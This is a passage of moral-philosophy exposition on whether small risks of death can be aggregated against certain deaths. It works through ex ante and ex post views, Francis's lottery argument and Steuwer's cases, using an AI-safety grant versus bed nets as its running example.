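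This objection works against limited aggregation only if the harm from the disease falls below the relevance threshold. Suppose every child would catch the disease without the vaccine. If each would lose a leg, their claims to vaccination are relevant, and 100 million of them easily outweigh 100 deaths. If each would instead lose six months of healthy life, or 1/100 of a death on the invented figures, a threshold of 1/20 excludes their claims, and the doctors are not permitted to vaccinate anyone. Yet vaccination would give each child six months of healthy life for an expected loss of about 26 minutes.

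Francis finds the objection persuasive but not decisive, and mentions two replies. One is that the vaccine turns out not to be in the interests of the children who die from it, which may matter more than what anyone could expect beforehand. This restates the ex post view, so it is hardly an independent defence. The other reply, from Alec Walen, is that people who stand to gain from the whole package would withdraw their claims against the risk it carries. That gives the right answer, but only by using people's prospects to determine which claims still count.

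Curran also objects that ex post views can reject an option that gives everyone better prospects. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to solve such problems with a mixed view that considers both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. The vaccine case counts against the theory that put bed nets ahead of Mary, but not directly against the nets, because nobody has to accept a risk of death to get one.

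### When everyone lives or dies together

Steuwer extends the comet series with a case called Gas. The government can release a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in California. The expected number of deaths is one, as in Wheel and Guns. But the worst-off Californian has only a one-in-40-million chance of dying, as does everyone else, so ranking people by outcome gives the same claims as listing them by name.

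The AI grant has the structure of Gas if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Everyone on the list, from first to last, has the same one-in-a-billion chance of being alive because of the grant. The ex post view therefore doesn't strengthen the AI claims, but it raises the strongest claim to the nets to 86 per cent of a claim against certain death. This makes an AI claim about 1/865,000,000 as strong as the strongest claim to the nets, whereas on the ex ante view it is 1/556,000 as strong as an average net user's claim.

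Curran uses this feature of catastrophes to argue that the ex post view won't help the case for AI work. In her example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for treatment that saves ten patients or fund research that halves a country's risk from AI. The research prevents 50 deaths in expectation, but it doesn't follow that it would save 40 more people than the treatment.

Curran accepts this reasoning for a variant in which each person's risk is independent, because the research is then almost certain to save about 50 people. In the original case, AI kills either all 100 million members of the public or none of them, so no possible outcome contains 50 deaths among them. The research has a five-in-ten-million chance of saving them all. Arthur should therefore consider 100 million claims against death and discount each by 99.99995 per cent. Curran thinks claims this weak are irrelevant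 to the patients' claims.

Her reason is that, in the variant with independent risks, Arthur could tell the ten patients he was letting die that about 50 other people would have died if he had helped them. In the original case he can't say this, because he is almost certain that nobody else would have died. The funder who chooses AI work over nets is in the same position as Arthur in the original case. Two net users will probably die, and the funder can't tell their families that the money saved anyone else, only that it had a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone.

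Curran concludes that an expected number of deaths has no moral weight of its own. It is useful when it indicates what will probably happen, and therefore what justification a helper can offer. This is why she treats two choices with the same expected number of deaths so differently.

But the fact that no outcome contains 50 deaths isn't enough to support her verdict. Suppose a ferry has an even chance of sinking with all 100 passengers, and a rescuer can either prevent this or save ten other people who will otherwise certainly die. No outcome contains 50 deaths here either, but the rescuer may surely protect the ferry, and can justify this to the ten by citing the danger to the passengers. Arthur's case differs because the probability is so small. Curran still has to show that a one-in-two-million chance of saving a life is irrelevant to a near-certain chance of saving one.

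She again relies on the sacrifice test for this, arguing that nobody may leave a stranger to die just to avoid a five-in-ten-million increase in their own risk of death. The doubt about Harry's duty to cross the road applies here too, because a single claim of this kind may be outweighed without being irrelevant.

Steuwer thinks Gas exposes a conflict within the ex post view. Its defenders say that a death is equally bad for the victim however many others die, so it shouldn't matter how a given expected loss is spread over the possible outcomes. But they also want to discount each claim by the improbability of the harm. Discounting leaves one full claim against death in Wheel, so the government must take Bob Johnson's leg instead. In Gas, it leaves 40 million trivial claims, so the government may release the gas. Multiplying each claim by the number of people who would share the same fate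 would remove this difference between the cases, but the football audience's annoyance could then outweigh Jones's pain.

This weakens ex post theorists' frequent complaint that the ex ante view is biased towards victims whose names are known. Ex post theorists avoid that bias when deaths are predictable, as with the nets, but not when everyone's fate is linked. *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) argues that society often has a similar bias, and usually takes more care to prevent deaths whose number it can forecast fairly accurately. A summary from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, gives the difficulty of estimating low probabilities as one explanation. That difficulty might excuse some neglect of AI risk in practice, but it can't justify Curran's verdict, because Arthur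 knows the probabilities.

### Discounting first or comparing first

An ex post theorist has to discount possible deaths at some stage. Otherwise, a one-in-100-billion chance of killing a bystander would be a reason not to relieve someone's migraine, as a commenter points out on *Summary*, an online digest of an earlier version of Curran's paper.

The helper can discount either before or after testing claims for relevance, and for the two grants the order decides the result.

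| | Discount, then compare | Compare, then discount |
|---|---|---|
| AI claim against the strongest net claim | One billionth of a death against 0.86 of a death | A death against a death |
| Is the AI claim relevant? | No | Yes |
| Total for the AI grant | 0 | 8.3 lives |
| Total for the nets | About 2 lives | 2 lives |
| Choice | Nets | AI work |

Curran, who credits Kacper Kowalczyk with pointing out the second order, rejects it because of a case about air travel. A new flight path over a remote island would make many journeys much shorter, but would create a tiny risk that a falling plane kills the island's only inhabitant. If the airline compares the claims before discounting them, it weighs a passenger's convenience against a death and finds the convenience irrelevant. It then has nothing to weigh against the islander's claim, however heavily the airline discounts it, so no airline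 could open such a route.

For example, if the islander has 50 years left to live and the chance of a fatal crash is one in 100 million, the route shortens the islander's expected life by about 16 seconds. If a million passengers each save half an hour, they save 57 years in total.

Curran is right that the airline should be allowed to open the route, but that case is about whether a tiny chance of death can exclude other people's smaller claims. The choice between the two grants raises a different question, which is whether a tiny chance of death can count against a larger one. Someone could answer no to the first and yes to the second, as Francis does.

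Otsuka's work also leaves open whether discounting comes before or after the comparison. Curran says that he proposed discounting because of examples like the flight path, and that discounting solves the problem only if it comes before the comparison. But Francis thinks Otsuka might side with the larger group even when a catastrophe is improbable, because Otsuka cares about the expected number of victims.

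### Steuwer's dilemma

The flight path case is also an objection to comparing first only if the airline compares claims across different outcomes. If it instead compares them separately within each state of the world, meaning each way things might turn out, then in almost every state no plane falls on the island. Nothing competes with the passengers' claims in those states, so they remain relevant. The airline then discounts them slightly, adds them up and opens the route.

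In *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* (2021), Steuwer argues that this version fails for another reason. He considers the claims people have if a particular state of the world is the actual one. This lets him count everyone who would die in a disaster, whereas a view that considers only the worst-off person's claim ignores the others. But he finds no acceptable rule for deciding which of these claims are relevant.

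In Uncertain Rescue, a miner named Anne is trapped underground, and the rescue money could instead cure a great many sore throats. There is a small chance that she is already dead. If the helper compares claims only within each possible state, the sore throats are irrelevant where she is alive but count where she is dead, because nobody then has a stronger claim. Even after discounting for the small chance that she is dead, enough sore throats outweigh her life. Since no real rescue is certain to succeed, limited aggregation applied this way would almost never protect anyone.

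The same difficulty arises with the nets. They have about a 14 per cent chance of saving nobody, and in that case a headache counts. On the invented figures, curing about 1.35 million headaches would then take priority over nets that save two lives on average. Lazar rejected a similar rule as a complete account but kept it as one component of his own view, so Steuwer thinks the problem affects that view too.

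If the helper compares claims across states instead, the result again depends on when the discounting happens. In Desperate Rescue, Anne has shown no sign of life for a long time, and the money for a rescue could instead relieve a large group of people of moderate chronic pain. If such pain is irrelevant to a death, a helper who compares claims before discounting them must send the rescuers, however unlikely it is that Anne is alive. This is the same problem as in the flight path case, except that the competing loss is more serious.

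A helper who discounts each claim by its probability before comparing claims avoids that result but faces a problem in a case called Anonymous Rescue. At most one of the 10,000 people on a sinking ship is still alive, nobody knows who, and there is a 50 per cent chance that all of them are dead. The helper can either attempt a rescue or give a small, certain benefit to each member of a very large group. Each person on the ship has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being alive, so each has a claim with only 1/20,000 of its full strength. That is probably too weak to exclude the small benefits, although the claim of a known person with a 50 per cent chance of being alive would easily exclude them.

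Nets spread their benefits over even more states. The chance that they save one particular user and nobody else is about 1 in 13,300, and the chance that they save two particular users and nobody else is about 1 in 24 million. A threshold of 1/20 excludes all claims from states in which the nets save two or more people, which leaves claims worth 0.27 lives instead of 2. Mary's claim would exclude even these.

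An obvious repair is to merge states that differ only in who survives. This works for the nets, because each user stands to lose the same thing. Steuwer objects that merging assumes the victim's identity doesn't matter, which ex post theorists are supposed to prove. Merging also fails if everyone on the ship faces a different harm, from losing a limb to dying, because those states differ in more than who the victim is. The helper could describe each state as one in which someone loses at least a limb, but would then ignore how much worse most of the harms are.

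Steuwer thinks the dilemma strengthens the case for the ex ante view. Ranking people by outcome, as in the table for the nets, avoids all three bad results. It gives Anne a nearly full claim when she is probably alive and a tiny one when she is probably dead, and it gives the ship's possible survivor half a claim. But this method discounts claims by their probability before comparing them, so it excludes the AI claims however many people the catastrophe would kill. On the versions that Steuwer considers, an ex post theorist who wants to count those claims has to compare claims before discounting them. The theorist must then let enough headaches outweigh the nets, or let the faintest chance of saving one life take priority over relieving chronic pain for any number of people.

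## The argument that small chances of death always count

If a helper discounts claims before comparing them, both the ex ante view and the ex post view exclude the AI claims. Francis rejects both views and argues that a small chance of death is always relevant when compared with certain death. He considers one person's risk at a time, as the ex ante view does.

### Texans, New Yorkers and Ted

In Francis's opening case, 100 Texans are certain to die without help, and eight million New Yorkers face a 1-in-10,000 chance of all dying together. A helper who knows everyone by name can either save the Texans or remove the danger to the New Yorkers, which would save 800 lives in expectation. The usual views both favour the Texans. Each New Yorker's claim is only 1/10,000 as strong as a claim against certain death, and because the New Yorkers live or die together, ranking them by outcome doesn't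 make any claim stronger.

Now suppose that a lottery will certainly kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers. The draw is truly random, so nothing determines in advance who will lose. The helper can either stop the lottery or save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die. Each New Yorker still has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. If that chance is too small to count against certain death, the ex ante view requires the helper to save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis allows that this difference in risk may matter, but he doesn't think it can matter enough to justify saving one person instead of 800.

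In a more extreme version, there are a quintillion Andromedans, who are persons with the same moral status as humans. The helper can either stop a lottery that will kill a trillion of them or save Ted's left hand. Each Andromedan's risk is one in a million, so the ex ante view apparently favours saving the hand. Francis thinks this alone refutes the view. Some people will distrust any judgement about a trillion deaths, but the case with 800 is already hard enough for the ex ante view.

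### From a lottery to a shared danger

The argument has two premises.

1. A helper should save many people from a harm that a lottery would inflict on them rather than spare one known person the same harm, and the reason is that the people in the lottery have relevant claims.
2. The relevance and strength of a person's claim don't depend on how many equally strong claims it competes with, provided there is at least one. Nor do they depend on whether the helper can satisfy other people's claims at the same time.

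Francis calls the second premise the Individualist Restriction and bases it on the separateness of persons. If one person's headache doesn't become relevant to a death when a million other people also have headaches, the number of people who share a claim shouldn't affect its relevance. The restriction covers only the strength and relevance of each claim, so a helper may still add up relevant claims. Even a utilitarian could accept it, by saying that every claim is relevant and that its strength equals the claimant's expected loss.

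The first premise implies that each New Yorker in the lottery has a claim that is relevant to Ted's. The second implies that a New Yorker's claim would be just as relevant if she were the only one who had to enter, with the same 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Now suppose that all eight million share a single 1-in-10,000 risk, so that either everyone dies or nobody does. Each person's risk is still the same, so each claim is still relevant. This is the opening case, so the New Yorkers' claims count there and outweigh the Texans' by 800 to 100.

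The argument doesn't depend on the kind of harm or on the figure of 1 in 10,000. Francis therefore concludes that, other things being equal, a claim against even a small risk of a harm is relevant to a claim against the certainty of that harm.

To apply the argument to the AI grant, suppose that a lottery will kill eight of the 8.3 billion people now alive unless a helper stops it, and that the helper could save Ted instead. Each person's risk is about one in a billion. If someone would stop this lottery because its entrants have relevant claims, and also accepts the second premise, they have to count a one-in-a-billion chance of death against a certain death.

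Curran would object to the step from separate risks to a shared one, because she thinks Arthur's research is much easier to justify when each person's risk is independent. But the second premise implies that independence can't affect anyone's claim, because each person faces the same risk either way.

Francis also appeals to the idea that a claim is irrelevant only if citing it against a stronger one would be disrespectful. He says a helper who protects the New Yorkers may be making a mistake but doesn't seem to disrespect the Texans. Curran, however, thinks that weighing minute risks against near-certain deaths does show a lack of respect.

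### One lottery, with 99 million entrants or one

The second premise is also the basis of Francis's case against the ex post view. He compares three lotteries, each with 100 million numbered tickets. The person whose number comes up dies, and if nobody holds that number, nobody dies.

| Lottery | Entrants | Risk to each entrant | Chance that someone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Lottery | 99 million people with one ticket each | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
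| Unfair Lottery | Ted, with 99 million tickets | 99% | 99% |
| Single-Person Fair Lottery | Bill, with one ticket | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

In each case, the helper can either stop the lottery or spare 99 million other people a broken finger. Francis assumes that a broken finger is irrelevant to a near-certain death, but that 99 million broken fingers are a much greater total harm than one death.

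Ex post theorists treat Fair Lottery like Unfair Lottery because someone will almost certainly die in both, so they have to say that the broken fingers are irrelevant in both. But the fingers must be relevant when only Bill enters. It is permissible to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, although the car might kill a pedestrian, and Bill's risk is even smaller than the risk from an average car journey. The ex post view therefore makes the fingers' relevance depend on whether millions of other people enter. This violates the second premise, because Bill has the same ticket and the same risk either way.

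Otsuka would reply that somebody will very probably die in Fair Lottery, and that this person is as real as anyone else. Francis asks who this person with a strong claim is. Suppose it is Bill, because his number will come up. If Bill's claim is equally strong when he enters alone, what the helper should do depends on a fact that nobody can know. Otherwise, the strength of his claim depends on whether other people enter.

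An ex post theorist could say instead that someone has the strong claim, but that who has it is indeterminate until the draw. Francis answers that Bill would definitely have only a weak claim if he entered alone, so by the second premise he definitely has only a weak claim in Fair Lottery. The same is true of every other entrant, so nobody has the strong claim.

Steuwer reaches a similar result with a case about polluted water. The pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities neutralise it with a chemical, which has an independent one-in-40-million chance of killing each resident. Across the state's 40 million people, the chance of at least one death is 63 per cent. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 people, it is just over 1 per cent. The ex post view could therefore forbid the state government to use the chemical but allow every county to use it,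 even though each resident faces the same risk whoever decides. It is also hard to identify anyone the state would wrong by using the chemical.

The second premise therefore has support beyond Francis's lotteries. Rejecting it also means giving up the natural reply to someone who argues that a million headaches are together stronger than one death. That reply is that each claim has to qualify on its own. Francis can't see how an opponent of full aggregation could answer differently, and challenges ex post theorists to find another reply.

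### Three kinds of strength

The argument seems to make a claim against a small risk of death both strong and weak. It is strong enough to count against a certain death, but Bill's claim is too weak to exclude a broken finger. Francis explains this by distinguishing three things that the "strength" of a claim can mean:

- **Aggregative strength** is how much a claim weighs once the helper counts it.
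- **Relevance-retaining strength** is how well a claim resists exclusion by stronger claims.
- **Irrelevance-making strength** is how far a claim can exclude weaker ones.

Voorhoeve's procedure uses the same measure for all three, which causes no difficulty when every harm is certain. Francis separates them in what he calls the Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance View:

1. People have claims against risks of harm. A claim's weight and its power to exclude others both depend on the person's expected loss of well-being. Its resistance to exclusion depends on the worst harm the person might suffer, with no discount for improbability.
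2. Claims compete when the helper can't satisfy them together.
3. A claim is relevant if its resistance is great enough compared with the power to exclude of the competing claim that has most of it.
4. The helper should choose the act that satisfies the greatest total weight of relevant claims.

Francis is more committed to the claim that small risks are relevant than to this theory. He gives known and unknown victims equal weight partly to keep the theory simple, and says that other versions could give known victims some limited priority.

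### The grants and the flight path

The table applies the view to the two grants and to Curran's flight path case. As before, a new air route would save each passenger half an hour but give an islander with 50 years left to live a one-in-100-million chance of dying in a crash. For simplicity, the table counts half an hour saved as half an hour of life.

| Claim | Weight | Resistance to exclusion | Power to exclude |
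|---|---|---|---|
| One person's claim to the AI grant | One billionth of a death | A death | One billionth of a death |
| Average net user's claim to a net | 1/1,800 of a death | A death | 1/1,800 of a death |
| Islander's claim against the route | 16 seconds | 50 years | 16 seconds |
| Passenger's claim to the route | Half an hour | Half an hour | Half an hour |

A net user's claim can't exclude an AI claim, because 1/1,800 of a death is far less than a death. All 8.3 billion AI claims therefore count. Together they add up to 8.3 expected lives saved, compared with two for the nets, so the funder should choose the AI work.

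The net users' claims count against Mary's for the same reason. If Mary's cure, the nets and the AI work each cost $10,000, then on this view the AI work ranks first, the nets second and Mary's cure last, as under full aggregation. The view always agrees with full aggregation when everyone stands to lose the same thing and only the probabilities differ, and departs from it only when some people face much smaller harms than others.

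The islander's claim can't be excluded either, but it doesn't exclude the passengers' claims, because each passenger saves half an hour, which is more than 16 seconds. The airline therefore counts everyone. A million passengers save 57 years in total, so the airline may open the route. The answer could change if the islander's risk were above about 1 in 44,000. The expected loss would then exceed ten hours of life, and with a relevance threshold of 1/20, the islander's claim would exclude the passengers' claims.

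Curran used this case to argue that helpers must discount claims before comparing them. On Francis's view, the helper discounts a claim when asking which other claims it can exclude, but not when asking whether another claim can exclude it. This view supports Curran's answer about the flight path but not her answer about Arthur, so the flight path case is no reason to exclude the AI claims.

The view also gives plausible answers in two of Steuwer's mining cases. Anne's claim excludes the sore throats if she is probably alive, but it can't exclude other people's chronic pain if she is almost certainly dead.

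### Should Ted come before 800 people?

Steuwer would reject the first premise. On his view, the New Yorkers have only weak claims because the lottery is truly random, so none of them is doomed before the draw. If someone had already drawn the names and sealed them in an envelope, he would have to give 800 people full claims, even though nobody knew who they were.

To support the distinction, Steuwer uses a story that Anatol Rapoport told about an Allied air base in the Second World War, though Rapoport couldn't vouch for its truth. Only a quarter of the airmen survived their missions. If half the planes had carried extra bombs instead of fuel for the return flight, half the men would have survived, but the others would have flown to certain death. The plan was refused. Steuwer thinks the refusal was right, and that it shows how much worse it is to doom people than to expose everyone to a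 risk.

Even if he is right about the pilots, the story doesn't support what he says about Ted. The airmen who kept the ordinary missions each faced a 75 per cent risk of death, so their case isn't evidence that an undetermined death counts for almost nothing. At most, it shows that dooming someone is worse than exposing them to grave danger, and someone who accepts that can still save 800 people rather than one.

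Steuwer also argues that priority for statistical victims leads to a cycle. He describes three choices:

- A vaccine would spare all 40 million Californians a two-month limp, but would probably kill about ten of them. The government may use it.
- A random process will kill ten Californians unless Bob Johnson loses a leg. Many people think the ten lives should come first.
- The government can spare either the Californians their limps or Bob his leg. It should save the leg, because a temporary limp is too minor to count against it.

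So the limps take priority over the ten lives, the ten lives over the leg, and the leg over the limps. Steuwer breaks the cycle by putting Bob's leg before the ten lives. He considers the reply that the vaccine is a special case because it improves everyone's prospects, but thinks the government could still use it if a small, unidentifiable group could not benefit from it.

Francis answers that limited aggregation leads to cycles even without risk, as in the choice between preventing a death, serious injuries or headaches. Another cycle is still unwelcome, but Steuwer also accepts limited aggregation, so he can't treat every cycle as a refutation. Most people would probably rather accept one more cycle than let ten people die to save someone's leg.

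Steuwer argues that describing the choice as ten deaths against one leg already assumes the ex post view. He would instead describe it as one leg against a tiny increase in the risk to each of 40 million people. Francis replies that both descriptions are true. When 800 New Yorkers will die, someone can give that fact moral weight without assuming that any of them has a strong claim beforehand.

An argument from the sacrifice test is harder for Francis to answer. In Steuwer's example, each Californian would have to call an ambulance to save Bob's leg, even if the ambulance had a one-in-four-million chance of skidding and killing the caller. None of them may put their own safety first, so none can complain when a third party saves the leg. Similarly, each of 8.3 billion people would surely have to accept a one-in-a-billion risk to save Ted. By the sacrifice test, their claims are irrelevant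 to his, and the helper must save Ted rather than stop a lottery that will kill eight people.

The sacrifice test therefore conflicts with the first premise. Anyone who would stop the lottery because its entrants have relevant claims has to give up the test for small chances of death, even if it works for headaches. One reason to give it up is that eight people die if everyone accepts the risk for Ted's sake, while nobody dies if everyone accepts a headache.

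Steuwer's position is less extreme than it may seem. In a case from Caspar Hare, a rescuer can go north and save one person for certain, or go south and save one of two people, decided by a coin toss. Steuwer thinks a 50 per cent chance of death is relevant to certain death. The two southerners' claims together balance the northerner's, and the southerners can also complain that going north would distribute the chances less equally, so the rescuer should go south.

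He also thinks that enough statistical victims can override a known person's claim, just as many people think that preventing a moral catastrophe can justify violating someone's rights, but he doesn't say how many are enough. If 800 is enough, he agrees with Francis about the New Yorkers, but for a different reason. The first premise would then be false, because the New Yorkers' individual claims would still be irrelevant. The AI grant saves about six more lives than the nets in expectation, which is unlikely to be enough.

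### Frick's two kinds of reason

Health planners face a less extreme version of the choice between Ted and the New Yorkers. Johann Frick's 2015 chapter *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* examines whether treating people who already have AIDS should take priority over prevention that would save more lives. Frick defends the ex ante view but doesn't think it covers all of morality. As Francis explains, Frick distinguishes reasons of equity, which come from individual claims and generally favour known victims, from reasons to improve people's well-being. The 800 New Yorkers would gain so much well-being that a helper should save them, even though Ted has the strongest claim.

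Francis replies that reasons of well-being need limits of their own. As Lazar pointed out, if a helper could add them up without limit, enough headaches would again outweigh a death. Frick therefore needs a rule that adds up unpredictable deaths but not headaches. That rule would itself be the account of limited aggregation under risk that everyone was looking for, and Francis doesn't see why Frick would still need reasons of equity.

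This objection shows that Frick's theory is incomplete, but reasons of equity may still have weight. A funder could count the AI claims and still give more weight to the net users because each of them has more at stake. The funder would then choose the nets only if a life saved by nets counted for more than 4.15 times as much as a life saved by AI work, since the AI work is expected to save 8.3 lives and the nets 2. The extra weight needn't be enormous, so even someone who accepts that small risks are relevant could buy the nets.

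Someone who accepts Frick's two kinds of reason might also agree that the 800 outweigh Ted but deny that the New Yorkers outweigh the Texans. The second premise is about claims. Reasons of well-being aren't claims, so they could depend on whether deaths are almost certain to occur. But those reasons would then have the same problem as the ex post view in Steuwer's water case, where the answer depends on whether the state or the counties decide.

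### Which description fixes the risk?

A person's risk can also depend on how the helper describes them. Francis illustrates this with a virus that has infected everyone in a city. Superman will die from it, while everyone else will suffer a harm just too small to count against a certain death. The helper can cure either Superman or everyone else, and knows that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, with a 50 per cent chance of each.

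If the helper lists people by legal name, Kent and Wayne each have a 50 per cent risk of death. The other residents' harms are relevant to claims of that strength, so the helper should cure the many. If the helper lists "Superman" instead, one person is certain to die, so everyone else's claims become irrelevant and the helper should cure him.

This also creates a problem for Francis's argument about Fair Lottery. If we rank people by outcome, as Steuwer suggests on behalf of ex post theorists, "the worst-off entrant" has a 99 per cent risk of death, and so has the strong claim that Francis says nobody has. Steuwer himself accepts a description only if it picks out the same person whatever happens, as "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" does.

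Francis proposes a rule for cases in which the helper and the people at risk all have the same information. Everyone who considers themselves at risk must appear on the list exactly once, with a claim that matches their own assessment of the risk. In Fair Lottery, each entrant puts their own risk at one in 100 million, so no entry can have a risk of 99 per cent. Any two lists that satisfy the rule assign the same claims.

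The rule fits Voorhoeve's procedure, in which the helper imagines being each person in turn. But an ex post theorist can ask why the helper should imagine being each person before the draw rather than after it. Francis concedes in a note that his appeal to individual standpoints doesn't settle when to assess a complaint.

One of Steuwer's cases raises a further doubt about Francis's rule. A doctor has to give two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, the same treatment. One has disease x and the other disease y, but the doctor doesn't know who has which. If the doctor lists the patients by name, their prospects are identical, so the choice looks like one about what is best for each. Listing them by disease shows that their interests conflict, and Steuwer thinks the doctor should recognise this. If the patients woke up knowing no more than the doctor, Francis's rule would require the doctor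 to list them by name, which would hide the conflict.

The rule doesn't cover Superman, because he knows who he is. It doesn't clearly cover the funder either, since families often know more than a distant donor about who is sickly. For the two grants, however, the choice of list doesn't change the result. Even if the strongest net claim is 86 per cent of a claim against certain death, as in the ranking by outcome, it can't exclude a claim that counts as a full claim against death when we decide what to exclude, so the totals are still 8.3 and 2.

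### How small a chance can count

On Francis's view, a claim against death is relevant to another such claim however low its probability. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance would count, but it would weigh very little. The nets save two lives, and the table shows the expected lives saved by the AI grant for several estimates of its effect, if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

| Cut in each person's risk | Expected lives saved | Better grant |
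|---|---|---|
| 109 in a billion | 905 | AI work |
| 1 in a billion | 8.3 | AI work |
| 0.24 in a billion | 2 | About equal |
| 0.07 in a billion | 0.58 | Nets |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0083 | Nets |

Because the population is fixed, the total can't exceed 8.3 billion lives multiplied by the cut in risk. A funder therefore doesn't have to pursue ever smaller probabilities, as might happen if the number of beneficiaries were unlimited. But the decision now depends on how much $10,000 of AI safety work reduces the risk, which is the least certain number in the comparison. On the ex ante view, a funder could be wrong about that number by a factor of a hundred and still be right to buy the nets, while on Francis's view an estimate five times too high would make the AI grant the wrong choice.

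Without a lower limit, tiny risks also become decisive when everything else is equal. In a case from Steuwer, a helper can save only one of two dying people, and saving one of them requires an ambulance that creates a tiny risk of death. If small risks of death always count, the helper must save the person who doesn't need the ambulance. Steuwer finds this as implausible as letting a sore throat decide who lives. A coin toss would give each person an even chance of survival, but the one who needs the ambulance loses that chance because of a risk that people ignore every day.

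Using the worst possible harm to decide whether a claim resists exclusion has a more serious problem. Suppose a million people have headaches, and each also has a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fatal complication. A helper can either cure them all or save one other person from certain death. Since each of the million might die, each claim resists exclusion as a claim against death does, but almost all of its weight comes from the headache. On the invented figures, the million claims add up to about 11 deaths, so the helper should cure the headaches, even though they would have been irrelevant without the risk of complications.

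The obvious fix is to test the headache and the risk of death separately. The headaches then don't count, and the risks add up to only a millionth of a death, so the helper saves the dying person. But this splits one person's claim into parts, whereas Francis wants a claim to reflect a person's overall balance of risks and benefits. The AI claims don't need this fix, because death is the only harm they involve.

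## Small risks of death against minor benefits

Suppose that a one-in-a-billion chance of death does count against a larger chance of death. The funder could still spend the money on a minor benefit, such as a slightly more comfortable day for a great many people. If enough of these comforts outweigh the AI claims, the funder may have to give up 8.3 expected lives to provide them. If no number of them does, it is hard to see how anyone may drive a friend to the airport, since the drive carries a small risk of death and only saves the friend some inconvenience.

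### A life, a headache and a long run of small risks

Lazar starts from three convictions that many people share:

1. Saving a life is more important than averting any number of headaches.
2. If a risk of death is low enough and the headaches are numerous enough, a helper should avert the headaches rather than the risk.
3. People may keep running such risks, even though somebody will eventually die.

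People often accept small risks of death for minor benefits. Lazar mentions that ibuprofen can cause dizziness, yet people take it for minor headaches and then drive, which slightly raises the chance that they will kill a bystander. One person will probably never cause an accident this way, but in a large population somebody almost certainly will. Similarly, if a highway authority plants trees because they look nice, a driver will sooner or later hit one and die.

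In the long run, these practices trade a few lives for a great many small benefits, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that no number of headaches matters more than a life.

### Dougherty's antidotes

Dougherty (2013) argues in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that the conflict is a real inconsistency. In his example, someone has swallowed poison and will get a headache and then die. A reliable antidote is certain to save the victim but does nothing for the headache. A chancy antidote also cures the headache but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing at all. The AI grant changes each person's risk by the same amount.

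1. A helper may give one victim the chancy antidote.
2. If a helper may give it to one victim, the helper may give it to each victim in a sequence of any length.
3. So the helper may give it to every victim in a very long sequence.
4. If the sequence is long enough, it is almost certain that about one victim in every billion will die and that the others will lose their headaches.
5. So the helper may make that pattern of deaths and cures almost certain.
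6. If it is wrong to bring about a pattern of benefits and harms, it is also wrong to make it almost certain.
7. So the helper may cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save one life.

A billion victims would not be enough for step 4, because there would still be a 37 per cent chance that nobody died. If all 8.3 billion people now alive had swallowed the poison, the chancy antidote would fail to save about eight of them on average, and the chance that nobody died would be about 1 in 4,000.

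Step 2 is the natural one to reject. Derek Parfit thought that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not if they will take it a very large number of times. Dougherty thinks this is a mistake when the risks are independent. If you leave home on Tuesday and wonder whether you left the gas on, whether to go back depends on that day's risk and inconvenience, and what you did last week doesn't change either. The same holds for the victims, since one person's antidote doesn't affect anyone else's. Step 2 would fail if the risks built up, as they would in a lifeboat that became twice as likely to sink with each extra child.

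Someone who takes the ex ante view can accept the whole sequence and still deny that headaches outweigh a life when the victim is known. Each poisoned person has better prospects with the chancy antidote, including the person it fails to save. Dougherty answers with another case, in which a billion people have swallowed the poison. The helper can make a billion vials of a drug that saves lives but leaves the headaches, or one fewer vial of a drug that does both. A roulette wheel then determines who gets the vials. The better drug improves everyone's prospects if a headache is worse than a one-in-a-billion risk of death, but one person is certain to die without it. Dougherty thinks it would be wrong for the helper to choose the better drug.

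Kowalczyk describes a similar case. After a shipwreck, one passenger is on a desert island and will die of thirst, while all the others are on an island where they will only get migraines. A rescuer can reach only one island, and fog hides who is where. If there are enough passengers, each of them has better prospects if the rescuer goes to the larger group. Yet a rescuer who could see through the fog and refused to add up migraines would go to the desert island, whoever was on it.

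The argument doesn't carry over directly to the AI grant, because step 4 requires independent risks and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone together. If a funder cures headaches instead of funding the AI grant, it is almost certain that the headaches will be cured and nobody will die. Treating that choice as leaving eight people to die would require the further premise that only the expected number of deaths matters, which Curran rejects.

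Dougherty doesn't say which conviction to give up. Besides the familiar doubt about whether anyone can picture a billion headaches, he points out that people may misjudge the risks because one in a billion feels like zero, and because they already run such risks and would rather not think they are doing wrong. Anyone who stops accepting small risks of death for minor benefits would also have to give up lifts to the airport, sushi and kisses, since these carry such risks.

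### Lazar's five extensions

Lazar thinks that a defender of limited aggregation can keep all three convictions. He sets four requirements for extending the view to risk:

- Enough small risks of a harm can outweigh one person's larger risk of a comparable harm.
- No number of minor harms can outweigh one person's high risk of a grave harm.
- Enough minor harms can outweigh one person's low risk of a grave harm.
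- Enough minor harms can outweigh a long series of such low risks, even if the series will probably kill someone.

The simplest extension applies his riskless principle to each possible outcome and averages the results. Suppose Xavier has a 99 per cent chance of dying and there is a 10 per cent chance that a billion other people have headaches. Saving Xavier is worth a million points. Curing a headache is worth one point, but nothing in outcomes where Xavier is dying. Treating Xavier is then worth 990,000 points on average. In one case in a thousand, the others have headaches and Xavier is not dying, so treating them is worth a billion points, or a million on average. The extension therefore favours treating the headaches, although Xavier is almost certainly dying. In the same way, it favours curing the sore throats over saving Steuwer's trapped miner.

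The ex ante view keeps the headaches from outweighing Xavier's claim, but it gives him too much protection. If he has a 50% chance of dying and each of many others has a 1-in-10-million chance, the view puts him first no matter how many others there are.

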